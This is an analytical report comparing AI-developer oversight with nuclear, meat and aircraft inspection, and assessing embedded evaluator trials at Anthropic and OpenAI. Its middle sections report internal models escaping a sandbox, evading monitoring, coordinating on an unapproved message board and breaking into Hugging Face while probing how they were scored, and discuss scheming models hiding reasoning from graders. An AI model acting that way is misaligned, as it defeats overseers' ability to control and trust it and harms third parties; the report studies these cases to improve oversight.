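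The government could also halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. Its order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could limit the political favouritism that worries Sexton.

ARI's plan seems the more practical of the two, because examiners would know what they were checking against and would not have to wait for a launch. But it would need many more skilled examiners than the government now employs. ARI expects the volume of work may eventually force the government to bring in private auditors.

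### What a week of delay costs

Ball's main objection is that every week of review uses up some of the few months in which a developer recovers much of a model's training cost. He adds that investors are building data centres for customers all over the world, so restricting models to a few approved companies could damage the wider economy.

Ball gives no figures for the loss, which depends heavily on whether rivals have to wait too. Suppose a model earns high profits for 12 weeks, until a rival releases something better. If a 30-day review delays only this model, the developer loses more than a third of that time. If the rival's next model also has to wait 30 days, the 12 weeks start and end later. The developer still pays interest on its investment and customers wait longer, but the loss is much smaller.

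The suspension of Fable 5 was costly because Anthropic had to withdraw its model while OpenAI could go on selling GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. A predictable review for every leading developer would avoid this imbalance, at least among American companies. Foreign developers outside the scheme could still use the review time to catch up, so Ball's argument would still apply to them.

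Developers can also bear some delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra entirely and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can also keep using a model internally while the public waits, so it still gets some value from the model, though the risk from internal use remains.

Ball's second argument, which may be stronger, is about safety. He thinks developers learn what good safeguards look like mainly from large-scale public use. Fable 5 launched with very strict safeguards, and he expected Anthropic to make them less intrusive once it saw how people used the model. A month with government testers cannot replace public use, and neither can a release to a few infrastructure companies, whose staff are unlikely to behave like ordinary users or determined attackers. But the argument works best for mistakes that a developer can correct. If a model gives a criminal real help with a biological weapon,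 tightening the safeguards a week later will not undo that help.

Nor does Ball want developers to go unchecked. He proposes licensed private auditors who would examine the company as a whole.

To reduce delays, a government could begin its review while the developer is still finishing the model. Most of the 30 days might then overlap with the developer's remaining work. Reviewers could build their tests on an early checkpoint and spend the last few days repeating the important ones on the final version. The developer would have to tell them what had changed between the two versions.

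## What permanent inspectors achieve in nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and aircraft factories

An inspector who works at the site every day should be able to see what has changed without waiting for the company to report it. American nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and aircraft factories have all had such inspectors, with mixed results.

### A nuclear inspector's week

The NRC first tried placing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1974 and made it a regular practice in 1978, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three.

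A resident inspector usually starts the day in the control room, looking for alarms and odd readings and talking to the operators. The resident then attends the plant's planning meeting to learn which of the day's jobs carry the most risk. After that, the resident may watch a pump test, tour a part of the plant that inspectors rarely enter, or read reports of faults that the staff have found. Residents also read the operators' logs several times a week. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) treats these activities as keeping informed, separate from inspecting. If a single issue needs more than about half an hour, the resident is supposed to begin a formal inspection.

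Formal inspections cover small samples, which inspectors choose from the equipment and repairs that matter most for safety. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) put routine inspections at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, including visits by specialists. This year's 38% cut leaves about 1,250 hours, or 24 a week for the whole site, not counting preparation and the daily rounds. The agency also dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important requirements into other procedures, as Morgan Lewis explains.

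At least one resident inspector should normally be at a nuclear plant on weekdays. For nights, weekends and holidays, the NRC asks for at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site, less than 1% of those hours. A resident may therefore hear within hours about a fault that sets off an alarm, but a hidden fault can go unnoticed until somebody happens to choose that equipment for inspection.

### From a finding to a shutdown

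When inspectors find a minor fault, they pass it to the plant's repair programme, and the NRC normally does not report or track it. The agency grades more serious findings by risk as green (very low significance), white, yellow or red. Anything above green generally leads to extra inspections. Resident inspectors present preliminary results to the plant's managers, and the inspectors' superiors may then change the grade before the NRC publishes its quarterly report.

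Residents cannot order a shutdown themselves. If they see something dangerous, they must tell the plant's staff at once and do what they reasonably can to prevent it. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if it violates its licence and poses an undue risk. Operators must sometimes shut a reactor down without such an order, for example within 36 hours if they find a leak in the barrier that holds its cooling water.

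The effect of resident inspectors is hard to measure. Events that raised the risk of core damage were about 60% less frequent in 2024 than in 2000, by the NRC's count. Sudden reactor shutdowns have been about half as common since 2020 as in the early 2000s. But plants had residents throughout that period, so the trend cannot show what would have happened without them. NRC staff still recommended keeping at least two residents at every plant, because daily observation helps them detect problems early and respond quickly to events.

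### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, even though the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant.

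The residents had plenty of clues. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, lists several:

- Unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, and stayed there after workers repaired a faulty valve in 1999.
- Workers had to clean acid deposits off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before then, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
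- Filters on the radiation monitors usually lasted a month, but they now clogged repeatedly and contained rust.
- During refuelling in spring 2000, a plant official said, he showed one resident a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid.

That resident did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought them significant at the time. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the senior resident knew about the deposits that spring. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor, because he had recently reviewed the plant's corrosion programme favourably and expected the staff to deal with the problem. The staff removed the cleaning equipment after one day, partly to keep to the schedule, and left some of the deposits behind. The plant's auditors praised the cleaning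 without looking at the lid.

So the wait for information was short, but nobody began a review. Another 23 months passed before the plant's workers found the hole.

The official reviews blamed much more than two inattentive inspectors. The residents did not know what the rust and acid could mean. Some NRC staff knew of tests in which acid from leaks too small to measure directly ate into steel at about four inches a year, but most of their colleagues did not. The regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with more troubled plants. In 2001 a visiting team chose which problems to examine from a list of short summaries and passed over the deposits on the lid, which the full report described as about 15 gallons of red-brown material.

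The reporting rules also played a part. The leakage was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. From 2000, the NRC restricted its inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance, and the leakage no longer appeared in them. This year's reforms raise the threshold for reporting again. At least one employee formally objected to that change, but the NRC kept the objection out of the public version of its proposal.

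The NRC was also slow to act on a related warning, and more resident inspectors would not have sped up its decision. In August 2001, after engineers found dangerous cracks at another plant, the agency asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in spring 2002. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then let the company wait until mid-February. GAO found that the agency had no specific guidance for such a decision. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance, but the NRC disagreed.

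### Meat inspection: the line waits

Charnock and colleagues include meat production among the precedents for on-site assessment of AI developers. Meat inspectors have far more control over the work than resident inspectors at nuclear plants. US law requires federal inspectors to examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, and a company that sells meat across state lines cannot run its slaughter line without them. Inspectors can stop the line or make the plant slow it down. Work on each animal has to wait for an inspector, so a shortage of inspectors delays production instead of letting uninspected meat through.

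This gives everyone a strong reason to keep inspectors at work. In 2013, budget cuts threatened to send them home without pay for several days, which would have closed plants across the country. Congress moved $55 million to prevent the furloughs.

Permanent inspection also gives companies a reason to want inspectors to work faster. Older systems for chickens allowed 35 birds a minute for each inspector. Under a system the Department of Agriculture introduced in 2014, company employees first remove defective birds, and one government inspector then checks up to 140 a minute. Some plants are allowed to run at 175, which leaves the inspector about a third of a second per bird.

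The traditional limit for pigs is 1,106 an hour, with up to seven inspectors on the line. In 2019 the department let plants that do more of the sorting themselves run with three inspectors and no speed limit. A federal court struck down the removal of the limit in 2021 because the department had not considered the danger to workers. The department later let some plants exceed the old limit again. In early 2026 it proposed letting more plants process 175 chickens a minute and removing the fixed limit for pigs at plants on the newer system.

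Unions object that faster lines injure more workers. Studies for the department, published in January 2025, found that 81% of the poultry workers and 46% of the pork workers they examined were at high risk of muscle and joint injuries. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more than line speed alone, and a plant can reduce that number by hiring more people.

Consumer groups doubt that anyone can inspect a chicken properly in a third of a second. The industry's best reply is that an inspector cannot see salmonella at any speed, so the time would be better spent testing samples and checking hygiene. This seems right, but it is also a reason to doubt the value of requiring somebody to look at everything. If an evaluator had to approve every new checkpoint of an AI model, the developer would probably press for quicker approvals, as the poultry industry has, and a quick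 look might miss the most dangerous faults.

### More inspectors at Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel the previous September so that others could repair rivets, and whoever closed it left out four bolts. Nobody recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check the panel afterwards, and the fault went undiscovered for more than three months.

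Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the Senate in June 2024 that his agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA planned to increase its inspectors at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier from 24 to about 55, and to have them spend more time on the factory floor watching the work and talking to mechanics. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in a six-week audit just after the accident.

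Later investigations suggest that the FAA also needed to make better use of what it already knew. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the agency's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective, and made 16 recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2025 that Boeing had long had trouble with how its workers recorded the removal of parts. The FAA's records and audit planning had not enabled it to recognise the pattern. Adding inspectors would not solve that problem if their reports were still treated in isolation.

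Neither investigation measured what the additional inspectors achieved. In autumn 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety checks itself and relaxed a cap on production, so officials evidently thought the factory had improved. But the cap, the inspectors and Boeing's changes to training came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each helped.

### The case for continuous supervision

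Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) that governments should supervise AI companies instead of relying mainly on fixed rules and occasional reports. Supervisors would have the right to demand almost any information and to decide what to investigate. They could also prohibit, delay or reverse a model's release, or order changes to the model.

The case for continuous supervision is strongest where safety can deteriorate quickly and unpredictably, as it can at an AI developer. Permanent supervisors would also have time to understand a complicated company, and the company would find it harder to prepare for their questions than for a standard test. Such supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only if accidents would be very damaging and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and only a handful of leading AI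 developers.

The nuclear example does not prove that the expense is worthwhile. Governments may supervise reactors so closely because nuclear accidents frighten voters, although the resident programme began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Nuclear inspectors also have agreed measures, such as leak rates and the estimated probability of core damage, and AI has few equivalents. This may be a reason to rely on judgement instead of rigid rules, but judgement failed at Davis-Besse because inspectors did not understand what they saw, and a supervisor of AI would have even less past experience to learn from.

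Some supervisors, such as British bank regulators, work mostly from their own offices rather than in the companies they oversee. A nuclear inspector needs to be on site to notice a corroded pipe or an exhausted operator, but much of the evidence about AI models is digital. An inspector across the city with live access to a developer's monitoring logs might learn of a change sooner than one in the building who has to ask for them. Still, people may mention things in person that they would not put in a report, and the NRC considers on-site inspection the most effective kind.

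### Capture and rotation

Permanent supervision increases the risk of capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Inspectors may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or may start to think like the company's staff they work alongside. Supervisors have a lot of discretion and often work in confidence, so outsiders may not notice when this happens.

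To keep its resident inspectors independent, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships, and has them inspect other sites too. They may stay at one plant for up to 10 years, compared with seven in 2022, and normally cannot return until they have spent at least four years elsewhere. Wills lists stricter remedies used in other industries, including rotation at least every five years and a ban of several years on taking a job with a supervised company. Regulators can also have a second agency check the work, or appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view.

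A drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the site. Davis-Besse's own engineers changed jobs so often that successive inspections of the lid lacked continuity, according to the NRC task force. The NRC can ease the transition between residents by sending a successor up to a year early. Rotation might be less disruptive at an AI developer, since much of what an evaluator knows about a particular model would soon be out of date. But knowledge of which employees to ask and how the company really makes decisions would be harder to replace.

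Rotation would not necessarily have helped at Davis-Besse either, where the residents seem to have trusted the company too much rather than knowingly favoured it. Another remedy on Wills's list, examining the same issue at several companies at once, might have been more useful. By the end of November 2001, inspections at every other American reactor of the same make had found cracks in the same type of part, while FirstEnergy was still arguing that its own inspection could wait.

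## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

A resident inspector may spend years at a nuclear plant, but no outside evaluator has yet stayed that long inside an AI developer. In the first two trials, evaluators spent three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. OpenAI has since agreed to longer visits, including a four-month one, but by early December it was already in a public dispute about how much it would let the evaluators see.

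### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, with Anthropic's agreement, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems.

This would have been hard to do from outside. A tester who can only send questions to a model cannot see the software that monitors it. Anthropic could build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders, but its engineers keep changing the real system and would have to update the copy to match, which the testers could not easily verify. Someone on site can also test a fix in the real system.

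The trial was small, though. One person spending three weeks on part of the monitoring can prove that weaknesses exist, but not that few remain. An evaluator who left in March also could not tell whether an April software update had created new ones.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on internal models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted internet access. The models exploited a weakness in the sandbox, evaded OpenAI's monitoring and broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI later said that it had temporarily slowed model development and that the incident had caused great cost and delay.

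METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators could ask OpenAI how it had assembled its data, and they requested more transcripts when the first set proved too limited. But they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

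An investigation like this largely avoids the pacing problem, because transcripts from July stay the same however many models OpenAI releases afterwards. With access to the model, though, investigators could have put it back in a similar situation, changed one detail and checked whether it behaved differently. That would have been a stronger test of the agents' motives than reading transcripts.

### From pledges to contracts

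The details of the break-in alarmed people across the AI industry, and in September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Evaluators welcomed the pledges but worried about how companies would carry them out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security weakness that an attacker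 could use, but it also means that the public learns about problems later.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which sets a 31 December 2026 deadline for hiring auditors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that explanation plausible. But he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and reads the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from it. A developer could meet a hiring deadline and still give its auditors very little access.

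Sixty-five days passed between Altman's promise and the announcement. OpenAI released two models in that time and a third the day after the announcement. The delay may not reflect bad faith, since lawyers and security staff may need several weeks to settle the terms of any first visit. But it does make short visits look inefficient, because negotiating each one from scratch could take longer than the visit itself.

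### What the four assessors are doing

Apollo Research is due to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to check Apollo's four claims about subversion, which concern training, tests, internal use and the detection of suspicious reasoning. Apollo plans one public report on the training claim and a second on the remaining three.

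METR has a narrower focus. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits and can sample checkpoints from the run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

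*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI only uses internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. If OpenAI uses the same tests on its next few models, any flaw Transluce finds in them could stay relevant for longer than a measurement of a single model.

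Researchers from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well be the fastest of the four arrangements for fixing problems, because the findings go straight to the people running the training. But outsiders have less reason to treat it as an independent check.

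### Examining a training run

METR's and Apollo's work at OpenAI involves what Apollo calls a training-run assessment. Instead of testing only the finished model, evaluators examine how it changed during the training that follows pretraining. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, evaluators test copies of the model from different moments in the run. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them and return the transcripts, or let them use the checkpoints directly, so that they can follow up on odd answers.
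- In data inspections, they study the examples, tasks and scoring rules that the developer used, along with the model's attempts at the tasks.
- In process reviews, they read a record of what went wrong during the run and what the developer did about it.

Apollo's main worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A scheming model could pass every test at the end of training if it misbehaved only when nobody was likely to notice and its reasoning was too obscure for people to follow. Earlier in training, it might not yet do both. For instance, a checkpoint from the middle of training might reason openly about how to please its graders, while the final model no longer wrote such thoughts down.

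Apollo thinks scheming would likely be substantially easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain. The case is still largely theoretical because, as Apollo acknowledges, nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge from ordinary training. Nobody therefore knows whether the proposed tests would detect one. A model could also learn to hide its aims before anyone tested the first suspicious checkpoint.

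Suppose a developer saves 40 checkpoints during a training run, and evaluators ask each one the same 1,000 questions. The share of deceptive answers is about 1% up to the 22nd checkpoint and 9% from the 23rd. The evaluators could then ask for the training data used between those two checkpoints. If they found one faulty scoring rule that rewarded deception, the developer could correct it and restart from the 22nd checkpoint. If hundreds of tasks each rewarded deception slightly, the problem would be much harder to fix. A tester who saw only the last checkpoint might measure the 9% but would have little idea which of these had caused it.

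The data also matter because they can show whether behaviour seen in an artificial test also occurred in training. A model that deceives a tester in an invented scenario is worrying, but it is worse if the model earned high scores by deceiving the software that graded its real training tasks.

Process reviews deal with the less obvious risk that engineers will train a model to write reassuring things without changing what it does. If engineers see alarming reasoning during training, they may add examples of more acceptable reasoning and carry on. This could be a sensible fix, but doing it every time alarming reasoning appears may produce that result. Each decision might look harmless by itself, so an evaluator needs to see all of them. Researchers do not yet know how much of this correction is too much.

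Apollo does not expect this work to delay releases. A pre-release review needs a final or nearly final checkpoint, so the developer may have to wait for the results. In a training-run assessment, evaluators can study earlier checkpoints while the run continues. If they receive one checkpoint a week during an eight-week run and need five days to examine each, they will have only the last one left to examine when training ends.

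However, the developer can release the model before the evaluators have finished. For early trials, Apollo suggests ignoring the release schedule, because most of the value would come from learning how to do such assessments. It also suggests practising on old runs, where a leak would do less commercial damage. This seems a reasonable way to develop the methods, but it would not protect anyone from the model now in training.

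Evaluators have already started with the simplest level. In a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

Apollo doubts that developers will pay for deeper assessments just to save money on debugging. A developer's engineers know its systems better than outside evaluators do, and they already look for faults that make the product worse. Outside evaluators are most useful for finding faults that don't hurt the product, which developers have the least reason to look for. Developers may therefore need some other reason to let them in.

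### What the evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI lets the assessors use some of the same resources as its researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics say this is still far less access than employees get. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

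Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. An engineer worried about a monitoring system may not want the company to know about the conversation, so having to involve OpenAI could discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from.

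OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

Restrictions also apply to what evaluators learn in conversation. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence.

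OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both groups can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. The internal models may be newer and pose different risks.

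The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee takes the report seriously, it could press for changes while an internal model is still in use, but the public would have to trust that it had done so.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace and equipment.

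Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and would have to tell the evaluators that reason.

Developers have secrets to protect. A competitor would need a large amount of a developer's training data to benefit much from it, so the developer can let evaluators read the data on its own computers and limit how much they copy. New training methods are harder to protect, because an evaluator can quickly memorise the idea behind one. Confidentiality agreements help, as do waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor.

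Courts could also order the disclosure of evaluators' records, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues still think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

Their concerns justify strict limits on what information may leave the company. They are a weaker reason to limit whom an evaluator may talk to inside it, especially if the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and works on a company computer.

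### The dispute over Apollo's access

The disagreement became public in early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

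Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced in November, and too little to assess the claims it was supposed to check. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, presumably because it thought limited access was better than none.

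OpenAI's position has some merit. Chen was referring to initial access, and the plan always had two stages. In July, Apollo itself had recommended that pilots begin with a narrow subset of training data because developers would find this less risky. Part of a single training run might be a good place to test the method.

But it would be a poor basis for the conclusions Apollo set out to reach. If evaluators see only the last stage of training, they cannot rule out that an earlier stage rewarded subversion. And no amount of training data would show them whether a model attempted subversion later, while employees were using it. In its November announcement, OpenAI also promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, which sounds like considerably more than part of one run, although the word "selected" left the choice largely to OpenAI.

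The two sides were still in talks in early December. If the four-month pilot began with the announcement and they do not agree until the end of the year, more than a third of it will have passed before Apollo knows what it can examine.

The dispute also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments about regulation. The company has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most capable models, and has offered outside assessors instead. But Faisal points out that this works only if the assessors' checks are independent and deep, and OpenAI currently makes the first decision about how deep they go. An assessor who disagrees can appeal. Transluce, for example, can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is meant to be independent, but it is part of the OpenAI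 Foundation's board, not an outside regulator.

### How long to stay and when to come

GovAI's paper describes three possible lengths for an embedded assessment. A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, a flexible one can run longer if the evaluators need more time, and a continuous one has no planned end.

There are also four ways to decide when evaluators come. The developer chooses the time of an ad hoc assessment, and the evaluator chooses the time of an unannounced one. Periodic assessments follow a calendar, and event-based assessments happen after a specific event, such as an incident or a major change.

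Ad hoc and periodic visits each have a weakness when a developer changes its models often. The developer can schedule an ad hoc visit for a quiet month, and a periodic visit may come long after a dangerous change. If a team spends six weeks on site every six months, the average wait before it can look at a change made at a random time is nearly eight weeks. For a change made just after the team leaves, the wait is 20 weeks.

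Event-based visits avoid this delay only if somebody notices the event, and Anthropic has reported cyber incidents in its own testing that at first went undetected. An unannounced visit makes it harder for staff to prepare a misleading demonstration, but the developer still has to let the evaluators in and give them working accounts.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI capabilities are advancing quickly. A permanent team could follow changes, investigate new concerns, and check whether an earlier fix still works, which the METR evaluator who left Anthropic after three weeks could not do. The team would investigate more closely after serious incidents and material changes. Until continuous assessment is feasible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after important events.

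They also want detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each would explain what the evaluators examined, the evidence for their findings, what remained uncertain and which earlier recommendations the developer had not carried out. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would control the rest of the text and say if a redaction affected the conclusions.

Some of the information would be old by the time the public read it, but evaluators on site could tell the developer's staff about a problem the same day. The paper recommends making a named senior employee responsible for the response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Regular reports would at least let outsiders see whether the same problem kept reappearing.

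The trials look quite different when set against how often OpenAI and Anthropic release models:

| Trial | Timing | Length | Typical gap between the host's releases | Length compared with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Ad hoc | Three weeks | 27 days | 0.8 times |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Event-based | Six days | 25 days | 0.2 times |
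| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Ad hoc, with a follow-up intended for early 2027 | Six weeks | 25 days | 1.7 times |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Ad hoc | Four months | 25 days | About 5 times |

The gaps come from releases between June and November 2026, so they are only a rough guide to Anthropic's pace in March. Anthropic upgraded its Opus models about every 75 days around that time, and three weeks is just over a quarter of that interval.

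A trial is not necessarily better because it fits between two releases. METR's evaluator at Anthropic studied monitoring, which may change little when a new model is released, and the Hugging Face investigators studied a past event. Apollo's four months could span about five releases, but that matters less if the team can move on to newer models as OpenAI trains them. If Apollo is allowed to examine only one training run, its final report could describe a model several releases old.

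The training run is a better comparison for METR's new work at OpenAI, because METR could study one large run thoroughly and still know little about the next unless OpenAI extends the agreement.

None of the trials in the table is continuous. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Goodfire and OpenAI describe a collaboration that will produce findings throughout, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

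Anthropic has come closest. Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access by mid-October. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models lasted 11 weeks, much longer than the March trial, but it still ended on a fixed date. By early December the broader access was less than two months old, about the time between versions of a single model line.

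## Whether a permanent team can keep up: delay and backlog

A permanent team with full access could still fall behind a developer. Each problem might take too long to find and fix, or changes might arrive faster than the team can review them. The arithmetic below shows how much each of these matters. Its inputs are illustrative because developers do not publish the real ones.

### How long a fault lasts

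As before, the total delay is the wait for information plus the review time (D) and the response time (R). With inspections T days apart and faults arising at random moments, the average wait is T/2, so:

average delay = T/2 + D + R

| Arrangement | T | D | R | Average delay in days | Material changes during one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 365 | 60 | 30 | 272.5 | 3 |
| Quarterly visit | 90 | 30 | 30 | 105 | 1.5 |
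| Daily data feed to a reviewer elsewhere | 1 | 60 | 30 | 90.5 | 3 |
| Resident | 1 | 5 | 30 | 35.5 | 0.25 |
| Resident at a developer that responds quickly | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

The last column is D divided by the average time between material changes, which is 20 days in this example. If the result is above 1, the system will usually have changed at least once before the reviewer reaches a finding.

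Replacing the yearly audit with a resident team saves 237 days. Of these, 182 come from learning about the fault sooner, which an automatic data feed would also achieve. The other 55 depend on the team itself, and on whether people who know the company finish reviews faster.

Once the resident is in place, the developer's response takes 30 of the remaining 35.5 days. Cutting that to three days would save almost four weeks, while inspecting twice a day instead of once would save six hours.

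A 60-day review is not unusual for AI. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, roughly 10 to 14 weeks earlier. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusions, partly because a survey of how employees used the model was weak evidence about overall risk. A developer could easily release an upgrade to the same line of models during a review of that length. METR's staff also had other work, so a dedicated team might have finished sooner.

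The formula also makes some generous assumptions, most importantly that every inspection finds the fault. If each inspection has a probability p of finding it, the average wait becomes T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. A resident with a 1% chance of noticing the fault each day would take about 100 days on average to find it. With a 0.2% chance, the resident would take about 500 days, longer than the roughly 274 days for a yearly auditor who finds such faults 80% of the time. If inspectors don't know what the fault looks like, as at Davis-Besse, their chance of finding it may be close to zero however often they walk past it.

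Faults may not arise at random either. If staff know the audit date, they can put off a risky change until the auditors have left, and the wait will then be close to T instead of T/2. Uneven gaps between audits also lengthen the average wait. Two visits a year, six months apart, give an average wait of three months. If the gaps are one month and 11 months, the average rises to just over five months, because most faults arise during the long gap.

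### How the work piles up

The formula also assumes somebody is free to start the review. If a developer makes two material changes every working day and each takes five person-days to review, ten person-days of work arrive each day, so the team needs ten people.

A team of six completes 1.2 reviews a day, and its backlog grows by 0.8 a day. After 80 working days, 64 changes are waiting, and a change made that day would wait another 53 working days, or almost 11 weeks, for review. The team would have cut the wait for information to a day, but the backlog would cancel most of that benefit. Six people for 80 working days is close to the size of the assessment that Apollo Research has planned at OpenAI, although Apollo does not intend to review every change.

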